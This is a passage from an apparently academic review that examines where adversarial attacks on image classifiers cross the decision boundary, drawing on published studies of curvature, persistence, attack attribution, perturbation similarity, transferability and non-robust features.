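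Flattening the boundary should make attacks agree more closely, because they can deviate less from the shortest direction when the curvature is near zero than when it is strongly negative. But adversarial training also moves the boundary farther away, and the possible deviation depends on curvature multiplied by distance. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same rough interpolation gives median lengths of 0.84 along the first direction and 1.5 along the tenth. Their ratio is 1.8, compared with 1.6 on the natural network, so the direction of the shortest perturbation is only slightly better determined.

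The curvature bounds in the theory section use the largest second derivative in any direction. If attacks cross the boundary where it bends most, averaging curvature over random directions would make those bounds look tighter than they are for an attack.

The main weakness of these measurements is that all the distances are upper bounds from a single attack. Each search depends on the ones before it, so a mistake in the first direction changes the other 49. The 1/*L* term in the objective still rewards a higher loss after the label has changed, which could push a perturbation past the boundary. The measurements also use only the L2 norm, so they don't show how many short L-infinity perturbations an image has.

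### Were the earlier curvature formulas wrong?

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard linked boundary curvature to robustness in 2016. According to Sun, their work was mainly theoretical and showed how a limit on curvature affects robustness to different kinds of noise. Later papers from the same group measured curvature, mostly in connection with universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many images. The curvature regularisation paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, described in the theory section, measured the curvature of the loss, which can be large even where the boundary is flat.

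Paiton and colleagues argue that two earlier formulas for boundary curvature are incorrect. One comes from Poole and colleagues (2016), who studied networks with random weights, and the other from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis. Paiton and colleagues tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal 1/*r* for radius *r*, and averaged the errors. Their own method was accurate to within rounding error.

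| Dimensions | Radius | Average error, Poole and colleagues | Average error, Moosavi-Dezfooli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 72 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 150 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 150,000 |

The errors are less damaging than they look. Both formulas project the matrix of second derivatives onto the boundary's tangent plane but leave it *n* × *n*, so it has *n* eigenvalues although the boundary has only *n* − 1 curvatures. The extra eigenvalue belongs to the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and it is zero in the formula from Poole and colleagues. Comparing that zero with 1/*r* and averaging over *n* values gives an error of 1/(*nr*), which matches every entry that Paiton and colleagues published for this formula. The real curvatures must therefore have been right.

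The thesis formula has a more serious flaw. It does not scale the gradient to length 1 before the projection, so a long gradient can make the extra eigenvalue enormous. The published errors are consistent with this one value being wrong and all the other curvatures being correct. Anyone who discarded that value or scaled the gradient first would have obtained the right answer. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed correct curvatures in their own settings. The sphere test is therefore a good reason to check the earlier numbers, though only weak evidence that they are wrong.

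### Noise around adversarial examples

Another way to study the boundary's shape is to add random noise to an adversarial example and check whether the model still assigns the new label. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) defined a measure of this called persistence. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. An image's 0.7-persistence is the largest σ for which at least 70% of noisy copies get the same label as the image, at that σ and every smaller one.

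The attacks started from ImageNet images of goldfinches and aimed for 28 randomly chosen target classes on two older networks, AlexNet and VGG16. The table gives average persistence for the successful attacks and for the original images. Momentum FGSM is a version of BIM that mixes earlier gradients into each step.

| Network | Attack | Natural images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | BIM | 0.0162 | 0.0050 |
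| AlexNet | Momentum FGSM | 0.0159 | 0.0053 |
| AlexNet | PGD | 0.0162 | 0.0050 |
| VGG16 | BIM | 0.0145 | 0.0012 |
| VGG16 | Momentum FGSM | 0.0149 | 0.0018 |
| VGG16 | PGD | 0.0145 | 0.0012 |

Natural images were about three times as persistent as adversarial examples on AlexNet and 8 to 12 times as persistent on VGG16. These ratios may be overstated, because the pseudocode in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024), the dissertation that contains the same study, returns the variance of the noise instead of its standard deviation. If the table lists variances, the ratios for BIM and PGD shrink to about 1.8 and 3.5, and adversarial examples would still be less persistent than natural images.

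The results for BIM and PGD are identical to the published precision. This is weak evidence that the attacks cross the boundary at the same point, because persistence is an average over many directions and BIM differs from PGD mainly in its starting point. All three attacks also take signed steps within an L-infinity budget, so they would probably end in similar regions even if they crossed the boundary at different points.

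Low persistence alone doesn't show that the boundary is curved. Near a flat boundary, an image's 0.7-persistence is 1.9 times its L2 distance from the boundary, so any adversarial example just past the boundary will score low. The averages seem to reflect this effect. Bell and colleagues also ran Carlini-Wagner and FGSM with and without a random start. The average over all six attacks on VGG16 was 0.0011, lower than for any of the three attacks in the table, so the other attacks must have produced even less persistent examples, as we would expect from a minimum-norm attack like Carlini-Wagner.

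Measuring persistence along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example gives better evidence. On the line that Bell and colleagues traced from a goldfinch to an adversarial indigo bunting on VGG16, persistence dropped abruptly around the boundary crossing. With a flat boundary, it would fall steadily to zero at the crossing and then rise at the same rate. They infer that the boundary bends in favour of the natural class, and suggest that adversarial examples lie inside cones or other highly curved regions.

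Very slight curvature can have this effect, because noise moves the image in every direction at once. Suppose the average curvature at a boundary point is 0.1 in a space of 3,072 pixel values, and the noise level is 0.01. The curvature shifts the noisy copies by about 1.5 noise levels towards the natural class's side, so roughly 94% of them land there. The same curvature would hardly affect an attack on an image 0.2 from the boundary, because curvature multiplied by distance is only 0.02.

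The cones in this account bow towards the image, which means positive average curvature, but Paiton and colleagues found mostly negative averages on natural networks. The studies used different networks, datasets and scales, any of which could explain the conflict, as could inconsistent sign conventions. Bell and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that found a tendency towards negative curvature, and take this to mean that each class's regions are highly non-convex. But a region is non-convex where its boundary bows inwards, towards the images inside it, and Paiton and colleagues call that positive. Bell's and Paiton's groups may therefore be using "negative" for opposite shapes.

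Some networks don't fit the cone picture at all. On MNIST, Bell and colleagues attacked networks of increasing complexity with L-BFGS.

| MNIST network | Natural images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, light regularisation | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, strong regularisation | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 0.35 | 0.027 |
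| Convolutional, 512 channels | 0.793 | 0.0929 |

On the one-layer networks, adversarial examples were more stable than natural images. Attacks on these networks needed much larger perturbations, and Bell and colleagues suggest that the networks lack the sharp conical regions of more complex ones. The same attack works on both one-layer and larger networks, so it does not need whatever feature makes adversarial examples unstable in the larger ones.

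### The angle at which attacks cross

In L2, the line from an image to its nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle. Bell and colleagues measured the angle at which lines meet the boundary, both for lines joining two natural test images and for lines joining a test image to an adversarial example.

They first found the point where the line crosses the boundary. They then drew 5,000 random points around it with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, attacked each one to push it across the boundary, and located its crossing by repeated bisection. These crossings form a small, nearly flat patch of the boundary. The patch's thinnest direction is an estimate of the boundary's normal.

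Lines to adversarial examples and lines between natural images both tended to cross the boundary at a slant, but the lines to adversarial examples were closer to perpendicular. An attack thus takes a more direct route across the boundary than a line between two images does, but that route doesn't lead to the nearest boundary point in L2 distance.

How much this counts against the nearest-boundary claim depends on the attack, but Bell and colleagues don't name the attack or the network when they report the angles, and neither does Bell in the dissertation. The network was probably a small one for MNIST, because a similar illustration in the dissertation follows lines from a handwritten 4 to natural and adversarial 6s. Also, 5,000 crossings are enough to determine the boundary's normal in the 784 pixel dimensions of an MNIST image, but far too few for the roughly 150,000 of an ImageNet image.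 On MNIST, the paper used the BIM and L-BFGS attacks.

L-BFGS minimises L2 distance, so a slanted crossing would mean either that it missed the nearest boundary point or that another class's boundary was closer than the target class's. BIM uses L-infinity distance, for which even the smallest possible perturbation crosses the boundary at a slant, about 37 degrees from the normal in the earlier Gaussian example.

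Bell and colleagues found that the gradients they measured at the boundary were not perpendicular to it. They explain that this happens because, with more than two classes, the other classes' probabilities can vary along the boundary. The same effect turns the cross-entropy gradient that DDN follows slightly away from the perpendicular.

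## Direct comparisons of the perturbations that different attacks produce

Attacks that fool the same network on the same image can produce perturbations that point in very different directions. On one ImageNet network, the average cosine between the perturbations of BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool was at most 0.31, an angle of about 72 degrees. Other studies show that attacks leave recognisable traces, but many of these come from the norm, the signed steps or the distance an attack travels past the boundary. They could therefore appear even if every attack crossed the boundary at the same point.

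### Equal steps along different gradients

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, compared the losses behind L-BFGS, BIM (which they call iterative FGSM) and Carlini-Wagner. They attacked a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and gave every attack a target class. L-BFGS and BIM both use the cross-entropy loss, which for a targeted attack is minus the logarithm of the target's probability. Reducing it moves the image along

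Σ *p*ₘ(∇*z*ₜ − ∇*z*ₘ)

where *z* is a logit, *p* is a probability, *t* is the target and the sum covers every other class *m*. At the start, the original class has nearly all the probability, so the attack simply closes the gap between that class's logit and the target's. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same gradient at this stage. As the original class loses probability, other classes affect the direction too. The weights *p*ₘ add up to 1 minus the target's probability, so the gradient fades as the target takes over.

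Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy attacks can raise the target's logit only up to a limit, while attacks on the logits have no such limit. This limit matters well past the boundary, because at the boundary the target's probability is at most one half, so the weights still add up to at least one half.

They then counted the steps each loss needed to change the label to the target, averaged over 1,000 images. They multiplied every gradient by the same constant in one comparison, and in the other they rescaled each step so that its absolute changes always added up to the same total.

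| Direction followed | Steps, same multiplier | Steps, same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient (L-BFGS) | 114 | 55 |
| Signs of that gradient (BIM) | 80 | 116 |
| Target's logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 126 | 95 |

BIM needed the fewest steps in the first comparison, because taking signs makes each step much larger. It needed the most in the second, which equalised the size of the steps in L1, and Ozbulak and colleagues therefore rank it last. Equalising in L1 puts BIM at a disadvantage, because BIM works in L-infinity. If the margin is linear, a signed step lowers it by only cos²θ times as much as a gradient step of the same L1 size, where θ is the angle between the gradient and its signs. With the 37 degrees of the earlier Gaussian example, BIM would need 1.6 times as many steps. An angle of about 46 degrees would explain the whole gap between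 55 and 116 steps. In L-infinity, the signed perturbations were much smaller than the others.

The gap between cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss is harder to explain, because both start in the same direction. Ozbulak and colleagues used adjustable weights on the two logits' gradients to keep the logits 20 apart, which may have slowed the attack. The Carlini-Wagner loss also needed more steps than the target's logit alone but produced a smaller perturbation, so the number of steps doesn't reliably indicate distance from the image. All four versions took plain steps, without Carlini and Wagner's distance term or the L-BFGS optimiser, so the results compare the signals the attacks follow and don't show where the complete attacks would cross the boundary.

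### What surrounds an attacked image

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured how far natural and attacked images are from the decision boundary. They moved from each image along random, mutually perpendicular directions and recorded where the predicted label first changed, and to which class. They used 1,000 directions for CIFAR-10, and all 784 for MNIST, both forwards and backwards.

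Their one new attack, OptMargin, modifies the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack so that the image and 19 shifted copies of it must all fool the network. It therefore looks for a point whose immediate surroundings are also on the wrong side of the boundary.

Around ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples, the boundary with the original class was very close in most directions. It was farther from OptMargin and FGSM examples, though still closer than it was to natural images. Region classification, a defence that labels an image by a majority vote over random points near it, shows how large the difference is. He and colleagues used 100 points. The table gives results for normally trained networks, with the size of the change measured as a root mean square over pixel values on the 0–255 scale.

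| Attack | Average change, CIFAR-10 | Correct after the vote, MNIST | Correct after the vote, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.82 | 95% | 71% |
| OptMargin | 1.13 | 1% | 5% |
| FGSM | 8.00 | 16% | 16% |

Without the vote, the networks misclassified every Carlini-Wagner example. FGSM had already failed on 9% of the MNIST images and 17% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the vote did little against it.

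He and colleagues also trained a small neural network to tell attacked images from natural ones, using the sorted boundary distances and the shares of directions that led to the most common neighbouring classes. For the normally trained MNIST network, this classifier mislabelled 9.6% of natural images as OptMargin examples and missed 7.2% of the OptMargin examples. The published accuracy of 90.4% is 100% minus the larger error rate. The same calculation gives 96.4% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, though from a test set of only 100 examples.

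These results are better evidence of how far past the boundary an attack stops than of where it crosses. OptMargin modifies the Carlini-Wagner attack to go further past the boundary, so the surroundings of its examples would look different even if both attacks crossed at the same point. On MNIST, a version of the classifier trained on Carlini-Wagner examples missed 74.1% of OptMargin examples, while one trained on OptMargin examples missed only 0.6% of Carlini-Wagner examples. We would expect this if the classifier had mainly learned to flag images too close to the boundary. The differences in persistence between attacks may also partly reflect how far past the boundary each attack stops.

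### Recognising the attack from its perturbation

If two attacks always produced the same perturbation, no classifier could tell them apart. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) examined whether the algorithm, network and settings used to make an adversarial example can be identified from the example itself. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 to classify images as unaltered or as the product of one of five attacks: PGD, DeepFool, the L2 and L-infinity versions of Carlini-Wagner, and a patch attack, which alters one small area.

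*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) used a classifier to predict both the attack and the size of its perturbation budget on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. *PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 180,000 attacked ImageNet images from 13 attacks, some of which simply blurred the image or reduced its contrast.

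| Dataset | Attacks | Accuracy given the true perturbation | Accuracy given only the attacked image | Same norm and budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Souri) | 5 | 94.2% | 57.5% | No |
| Tiny ImageNet (Souri) | 5 | 95.7% | 59.4% | No |
| Imagenette (Nicholson) | 5 | 99.4% | – | For three attacks |
| ImageNet (Ambati) | 13 | – | 80.1% | No |

The perturbation is thus far more informative than the attacked image, where the original picture hides it. When Nicholson and Emanuele estimated the perturbation by compressing the attacked image as a JPEG and subtracting the result, accuracy was still about 85%.

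More recent work studies other kinds of data. *ReLATE+* (2025) sorts attacks on time series into two groups, with FGSM, BIM and APGD in one and DeepFool and the Boundary Attack in the other. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports a classifier that reached 97% accuracy across eight attacks on network-traffic data. It was nearly perfect on DeepFool, FGSM and PGD, and somewhat less reliable on both versions of Carlini-Wagner.

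### Where the traces come from

Differences in norm and size could explain much of the success in the two studies that didn't match them. Souri and colleagues ran the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner with its constant *c* set to 100 or 1,000. Constants that large tend to lengthen the perturbations, so length alone might distinguish them from DeepFool's, although both attacks use L2. Size matters even within one attack. Ambati and colleagues' classifier recognised FGSM in 74.9% of cases at a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale and in 94.5% at 16.

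Nicholson and Emanuele provide a better test. Their classifier had 17 classes, 12 of which paired FGSM, PGD or Square Attack with one of four L-infinity budgets. If it had identified every norm and budget correctly but chosen at random among these three attacks, its accuracy would have been about 53%. Its actual accuracy was 99.4%, which means that the attacks produce distinguishable perturbations even when norm and budget match.

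But those traces may have nothing to do with the boundary. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, Square Attack changes pixels in blocks, and PGD, which took 250 steps of ε/100 in this study, can change a pixel by any amount between −ε and +ε. The pixel changes alone could therefore be enough to identify each attack. The difference between FGSM and PGD does show that the network isn't linear within the perturbation budget. If the gradient had kept the same signs throughout, PGD's steps would have carried it to the same corner of the allowed region as FGSM, and the classifier could only have guessed between the two.

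Traces are also recognisable across networks. Ambati and colleagues trained their classifier only on attacks against a ResNet-50, and it recognised 75.4% of new attacks on that network, 73.6% of attacks on a DenseNet-121 and 69.8% of attacks on an Inception v3. We would expect a larger drop if the traces depended mainly on where each attack crossed one network's boundary. But the networks may have similar boundaries, so this is only moderate evidence that the traces come from the attack algorithms.

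The same classifier most often confused DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NewtonFool, another attack that makes very small changes. Ambati and colleagues' explanation is that these perturbations are nearly invisible and so hard to identify from the attacked image. The confusion therefore doesn't necessarily mean that attacks seeking small perturbations converge on the same ones. Identical perturbations are also unlikely because the study's dataset lists DeepFool under L-infinity and the other two under L2.

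Souri and colleagues also looked for differences inside the attacked network by measuring how strongly the loss depended on each filter's weights for attacked images, relative to unaltered images. PGD, the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner and the patch attack mostly affected the final layers, DeepFool the early layers, and the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner nearly all of them. They conclude that the attacks affect networks in qualitatively different ways. However, these measurements also depend on how far past the decision boundary each attack stopped, because the loss and its gradients change with that distance.

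### How similar the perturbations are

A classifier can accurately recognize which attack produced a perturbation even when the attacks' perturbations are very similar. Suppose two attacks find the same perturbation, but one adds a faint fixed pattern at right angles to it and a tenth as long. The cosine between the two results is still 0.995, yet a classifier could learn the pattern and identify the attack almost every time. Measuring how similar the perturbations are therefore requires computing the cosines between them.

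*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) directly compares the perturbations that BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool produce on 200 ImageNet images. It compares only the part of each perturbation that covers the labelled object, which is slightly less than half of the image on average.

| Perturbations compared | Average cosine between attacks |
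|---|---|
| From one ResNet-50 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| Averaged over 270 networks | 0.40 to 0.58 |
| Averaged over 270 networks, with ten noisy copies of each image | 0.43 to 0.64 |

Two random perturbations of that many pixel values would have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero, so the attacks share part of their direction. But the cosines for one network are much too low for the attacks to have crossed the boundary at the same point. BIM's signed steps can't explain the low cosines, because taking signs alone lowers the cosine only to about 0.80 in the Gaussian example. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool both minimise L2 distance, so without overshoot their cosine would be 1 if both had found the same nearest point, but their average cosine was no higher than 0.31.

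DeepFool may have caused much of the disagreement, since its perturbations on larger CIFAR-10 networks were also far from perpendicular to the boundary. Menn and colleagues may have added to it by requiring Carlini-Wagner to reach a margin of −5 instead of stopping at the boundary, and by using a single value of *c* for every image. The low cosines are therefore good evidence that these attacks, as researchers commonly run them, produce different perturbations, but weaker evidence that two well-tuned L2 attacks would.

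Menn and colleagues attribute the higher cosines after averaging to features of the original image that all the attacks try to suppress, and they regard the rest of each perturbation as mostly noise. This supports the claim that attacks exploit shared features, but not that they cross the boundary at the same point, because an averaged perturbation doesn't lead to the nearest boundary point of any particular network. BIM's perturbations are also about the same size on every network, while those of the other two attacks should be longer where the boundary is farther away, so their averages give more weight to networks with distant boundaries.

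Different directions can still fool the same network. Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each pixel change in the perturbations from the ResNet-50 and set its size to 0.02, so that all the perturbations had the same L2 and L-infinity size. The network's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 0% with BIM's directions, 4.5% with DeepFool's and 7.0% with Carlini-Wagner's, but only to 82.0% with random signs. Most attacks on an ordinary network need much less than a change of 0.02 in every pixel value, so the test shows that all three directions lead across the boundary but doesn't show that they lead to nearby parts of it.

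### The class that each attack reaches

If two attacks cross into different classes, they must have crossed the decision boundary at different points, except where several classes meet. None of these studies counts how often attacks end in the same class over a whole test set, though He et al. give examples for three images.

| Correct class | Carlini-Wagner | OptMargin | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
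| 8 (MNIST) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Deer (CIFAR-10) | Horse | Horse | Horse |
| Eggnog (ImageNet) | Espresso | Beer glass | Coffee mug |

Three images are too few to estimate how often the attacks reach the same class. The classes are also only those where each attack ended, and FGSM, which goes much farther than the other two, could have entered a different class first. ImageNet has many classes, so there are more ways for the attacks' results to differ, but some of those classes are nearly interchangeable.

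### A control for norm, signs and overshoot

A fair comparison would run every attack in the same norm on the same images and network. A line search would then remove any overshoot by shortening each perturbation to the point where it crosses the decision boundary. Scaling the shortened perturbations to the same length would prevent a classifier from identifying the attack by size.

Each attack should also run several times from different random starts. If the perturbations from two runs of PGD have a cosine similarity of 0.5, then a cosine similarity of 0.5 between PGD and another attack is not evidence that the two attacks work differently. If repeated runs of each attack agree closely but the attacks disagree with each other, they are reaching different parts of the boundary. Checking the class just past each crossing point would show whether those parts border different classes.

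A two-class linear classifier would show how much of the signature comes from the algorithms alone. In L2, all the attacks should cross its boundary at the same point, so any trace that still distinguishes them after the line search must be a by-product of how they work, such as leftover noise from a random start. Traces that appear only on the deep network would be better evidence that its boundary leads the attacks to different places.

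None of the studies above includes all of these steps. Nicholson and Emanuele matched the norm and budget for three attacks but compared the full perturbations, including any overshoot. Menn and colleagues measured cosines on the same images and network, but they did not match norms, use a line search, or repeat runs as a baseline.

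## Experiments on transfer and on the features that perturbations use

A perturbation made for one network often fools another. This is good evidence that attacks exploit something both networks learned from the data. But the perturbation that leads to the nearest boundary point may be one of the least likely to work on another network.

### What transfer is evidence of

An adversarial example transfers when it fools a network other than the one used to make it. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Szegedy and colleagues first found transfer between networks trained on different data. Papernot and colleagues then found it between different architectures, and between neural networks and other kinds of classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also reports transfer between models trained for different tasks, such as object detection and labelling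 every pixel of an image.

An attack follows the gradient of the source network, so the perturbation cannot be fitted to the details of any other network. If it also fools another network, both networks must respond to the same change in the image. Two different kinds of classifier trained for the same task share little besides that task and the data, so the shared weakness probably comes from those.

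Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea with a perturbation computed without a network. They moved each MNIST image of a handwritten 3 or 7 by an L2 distance of 4, in the direction from the average image of its own class to that of the other.

| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
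| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Every classifier lost accuracy, although the direction came only from the data. A length of 4 is large for these images, and some of them faintly show the other digit.

Another experiment by Tramèr and colleagues shows that transfer isn't inevitable. On the same digits, gradient perturbations transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two central pixels in each image, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, but a quadratic one can rely on it completely. After retraining, small perturbations still fooled each classifier but no longer transferred between them. The two classifiers had learned different features from the same images, so their boundaries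 were close in different directions.

### Counting transferable directions

Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a network. Suppose the loss is linear near the image, and a perturbation of fixed length works only if its cosine with the gradient is at least α. They prove that the largest number of mutually perpendicular perturbations that can work is 1/α², rounded down. With α = 0.2, the maximum is 25.

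The table gives their averages for two pairs of MNIST networks, with perturbations of L2 length up to 5. "Mixtures" are random perturbations from the space that the successful directions span.

| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fooled the source network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fooled the other network | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Mixtures that fooled the source network | 99% | 80% |
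| Mixtures that fooled the other network | 89% | 63% |

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, calls such directions a good indicator of the size of the adversarial space, though not a basis for it. But the number of directions also depends heavily on the length of the perturbations. If a flat boundary is at distance *d*, perturbations of length ε need a cosine of only *d*/ε with the gradient to reach it, so about (ε/*d*)² mutually perpendicular perturbations can do so. At a length of 5, 44 such perturbations can reach a single flat boundary 0.75 away, each 81 degrees from the gradient and more than six times as long as the shortest perturbation. The result therefore doesn't show that 44 separate short perturbations cross the boundary. By contrast, the perpendicular perturbations that Paiton and colleagues found were mostly only moderately longer than the shortest.

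The mixtures may have transferred so well because they were closer to the gradient. If Tramèr and colleagues combined the directions with positive weights, the parts along the gradient would add up and the other parts would tend to cancel. This would explain why 63% of the mixtures fooled the second convolutional network, although only about one in seven of the separate directions did.

### How far apart the boundaries are

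Tramèr and colleagues compared boundaries directly by moving each MNIST image along a straight line and recording where each network changed its label. Along the source network's loss gradient, the source network's boundary was at an average L2 distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 nearer or farther. A perturbation about 20% longer than the source network requires would therefore fool a typical second network. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, or 38% of the distance to the source network's boundary. The gradient attack used a perturbation of length 5, which was long enough to cross either second network's boundary as well.

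The models' boundaries were also close together in directions not chosen by an attack. On lines from an image towards either a real image of another class or a random point, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance to the boundary for most pairs of models. The models seem to divide up the image space in broadly similar ways, so adversarial examples for one would tend to fool another.

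Two networks can have a small gap between their boundaries along one line but different nearest boundary points. Suppose both boundaries are flat and 1.64 from the image, but the shortest perturbations to them are 33 degrees apart. In the direction of the shortest perturbation to the first boundary, the second is 1.96 from the image, so the gap is 0.32, which matches the measured average. Perturbations can therefore transfer easily between networks whose nearest boundary points are clearly different.

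### Why the shortest perturbation may not transfer

In a hypothetical example with an image at the origin, network A has the margin 1 − *x*₁ − 3*x*₂, and network B has the margin 1 − *x*₁. Both margins depend on *x*₁, but only A's depends on *x*₂. A's nearest boundary point in L2 is (0.1, 0.3), at a distance of 0.32. At that point B's margin has fallen only from 1 to 0.9, so the perturbation doesn't transfer. It has to be ten times as long to reach B's boundary, where A's margin is −9.

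A perfect minimum-norm attack on A therefore puts most of its perturbation into the feature that B ignores. An attack that continues in the same direction past A's boundary can fool both networks. The norm also matters, because a signed step changes *x*₁ and *x*₂ equally instead of concentrating on the direction to which A is most sensitive. Such a step needs to be only four times as large to fool B as to fool A.

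Tramèr and colleagues tested an attack that looks for a perturbation within the region around the image where the source network is exactly linear. It can find smaller perturbations than a gradient step can, but only 17% of its successful perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient step at a length of 5. For 70% of the images, none of the perpendicular perturbations it found fooled the second network.

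The comparison didn't match the perturbations' lengths, so stopping near the boundary could account for much of the difference. If the second network's boundary were equally likely to be nearer or farther than the first network's, a perturbation that stopped exactly on the first network's boundary would transfer about half the time. The actual rate was much lower, which suggests that the direction was also fitted to the first network, although the second network may have been harder to fool. Either way, the result fits the view of Demontis and colleagues that maximum-confidence attacks transfer better.

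The effect of taking more steps on transfer is less clear. Recomputing the gradient helps an attack go further past the source network's boundary, which should help transfer, but it also lets the attack follow details that only the source network has. A fair test would compare single-step and iterative attacks first at the same perturbation length, and then at the same margin on the source network.

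Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Examples* reports that Liu and colleagues found untargeted examples much more transferable than targeted ones on ImageNet. A targeted example has to reach the same wrong class in both networks, whereas an untargeted one can land in any wrong class.

### Training on relabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks share a set of real patterns that they learn from the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every image to make the average as low as possible. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but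 a small perturbation can reverse it.

They tested the idea by building a training set that looks mislabelled.

1. They took an image and chose a new class for it.
2. They used a fixed-budget attack to make a normally trained network assign that class.
3. They gave the altered image the new class as its label.
4. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones.

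The fresh network classified the ordinary images with good accuracy, even though its training labels looked wrong to a person. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class. If they had depended only on peculiarities of the attacked network's weights, the fresh network would not have learned to classify ordinary images.

In one version of the experiment, the new class was random, so the visible content of an image gave almost no information about its label. In another, all images from a given class received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would give ordinary images that wrong label and do worse than guessing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) repeated both versions with PGD and again found that the networks learned to classify ordinary images.

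This is strong evidence that PGD perturbations contain features of the data, but it covers only one type of attack. The method also pushes each image well into the new class, and a perturbation that stopped at the boundary might contain too little of the pattern for another network to learn it. Repeating the experiment with Carlini-Wagner or DDN would show whether the shortest perturbations contain the same features.

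Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They rebuilt the training images so that each produced nearly the same response as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images had good accuracy under attack. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt images.

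### Perturbations that only one network responds to

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes. They cited Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features. A new network trained on these examples can't learn to classify real images. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs. In the two-network example above, *x*₂ would be a bug of network A.

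Crawford and colleagues made bugs by attacking one network while requiring that the resulting images not fool a group of identically trained networks. They compared these images with the results of an ordinary targeted PGD attack, using 100 steps and an L-infinity budget of 16/255 for both. They then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in the network's training.

| Images after the random changes | Kept the attack's label | Returned to the original label |
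|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| PGD that avoids transfer | 3.9% | 85.7% |

A new network trained on the adversarial images that don't transfer didn't learn to classify real images. The attacked network thus has at least two kinds of adversarial example within the same perturbation budget, and only one kind contains features that other networks share.

To find out how often ordinary PGD uses each kind, Crawford and colleagues ran the original and attacked images through four other networks trained from different random starts. They measured how much the networks' average prediction changed and divided that by the typical difference in prediction between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely changed the average prediction, and a score of 1 means that the change was as large as the typical difference between the classes.

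On a normally trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful examples had scores near 0 when the budget was small. At larger budgets, most perturbations substantially changed the other networks' predictions. With the adversarially trained network, this required a budget of about 32/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than non-robust features do. If so, the perturbation that reaches the nearest boundary point would often exploit a bug, and a minimum-norm attack would tend to exploit a different weakness from PGD with a large budget.

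But the score can rise with the budget even if the attack never changes direction. In the two-network example, the perturbation (0.1, 0.3) barely affects B and would count as a bug, while (1, 3), which has the same direction, reaches B's boundary and would count as a shared feature. Separating the two explanations would require scaling the perturbations made with different budgets to the same length before testing them on the other networks.

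Researchers still dispute how general the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) accepts that shared non-robust features explain transfer well, but examines them across several training methods, including self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without labels.

### Interference between overlapping features

Two more recent explanations are based on how networks store features. A layer with *m* units has only *m* perpendicular directions, but a network can store more than *m* features by letting their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If two feature directions of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, activating one by 1 also activates the other by 0.5. This interference stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

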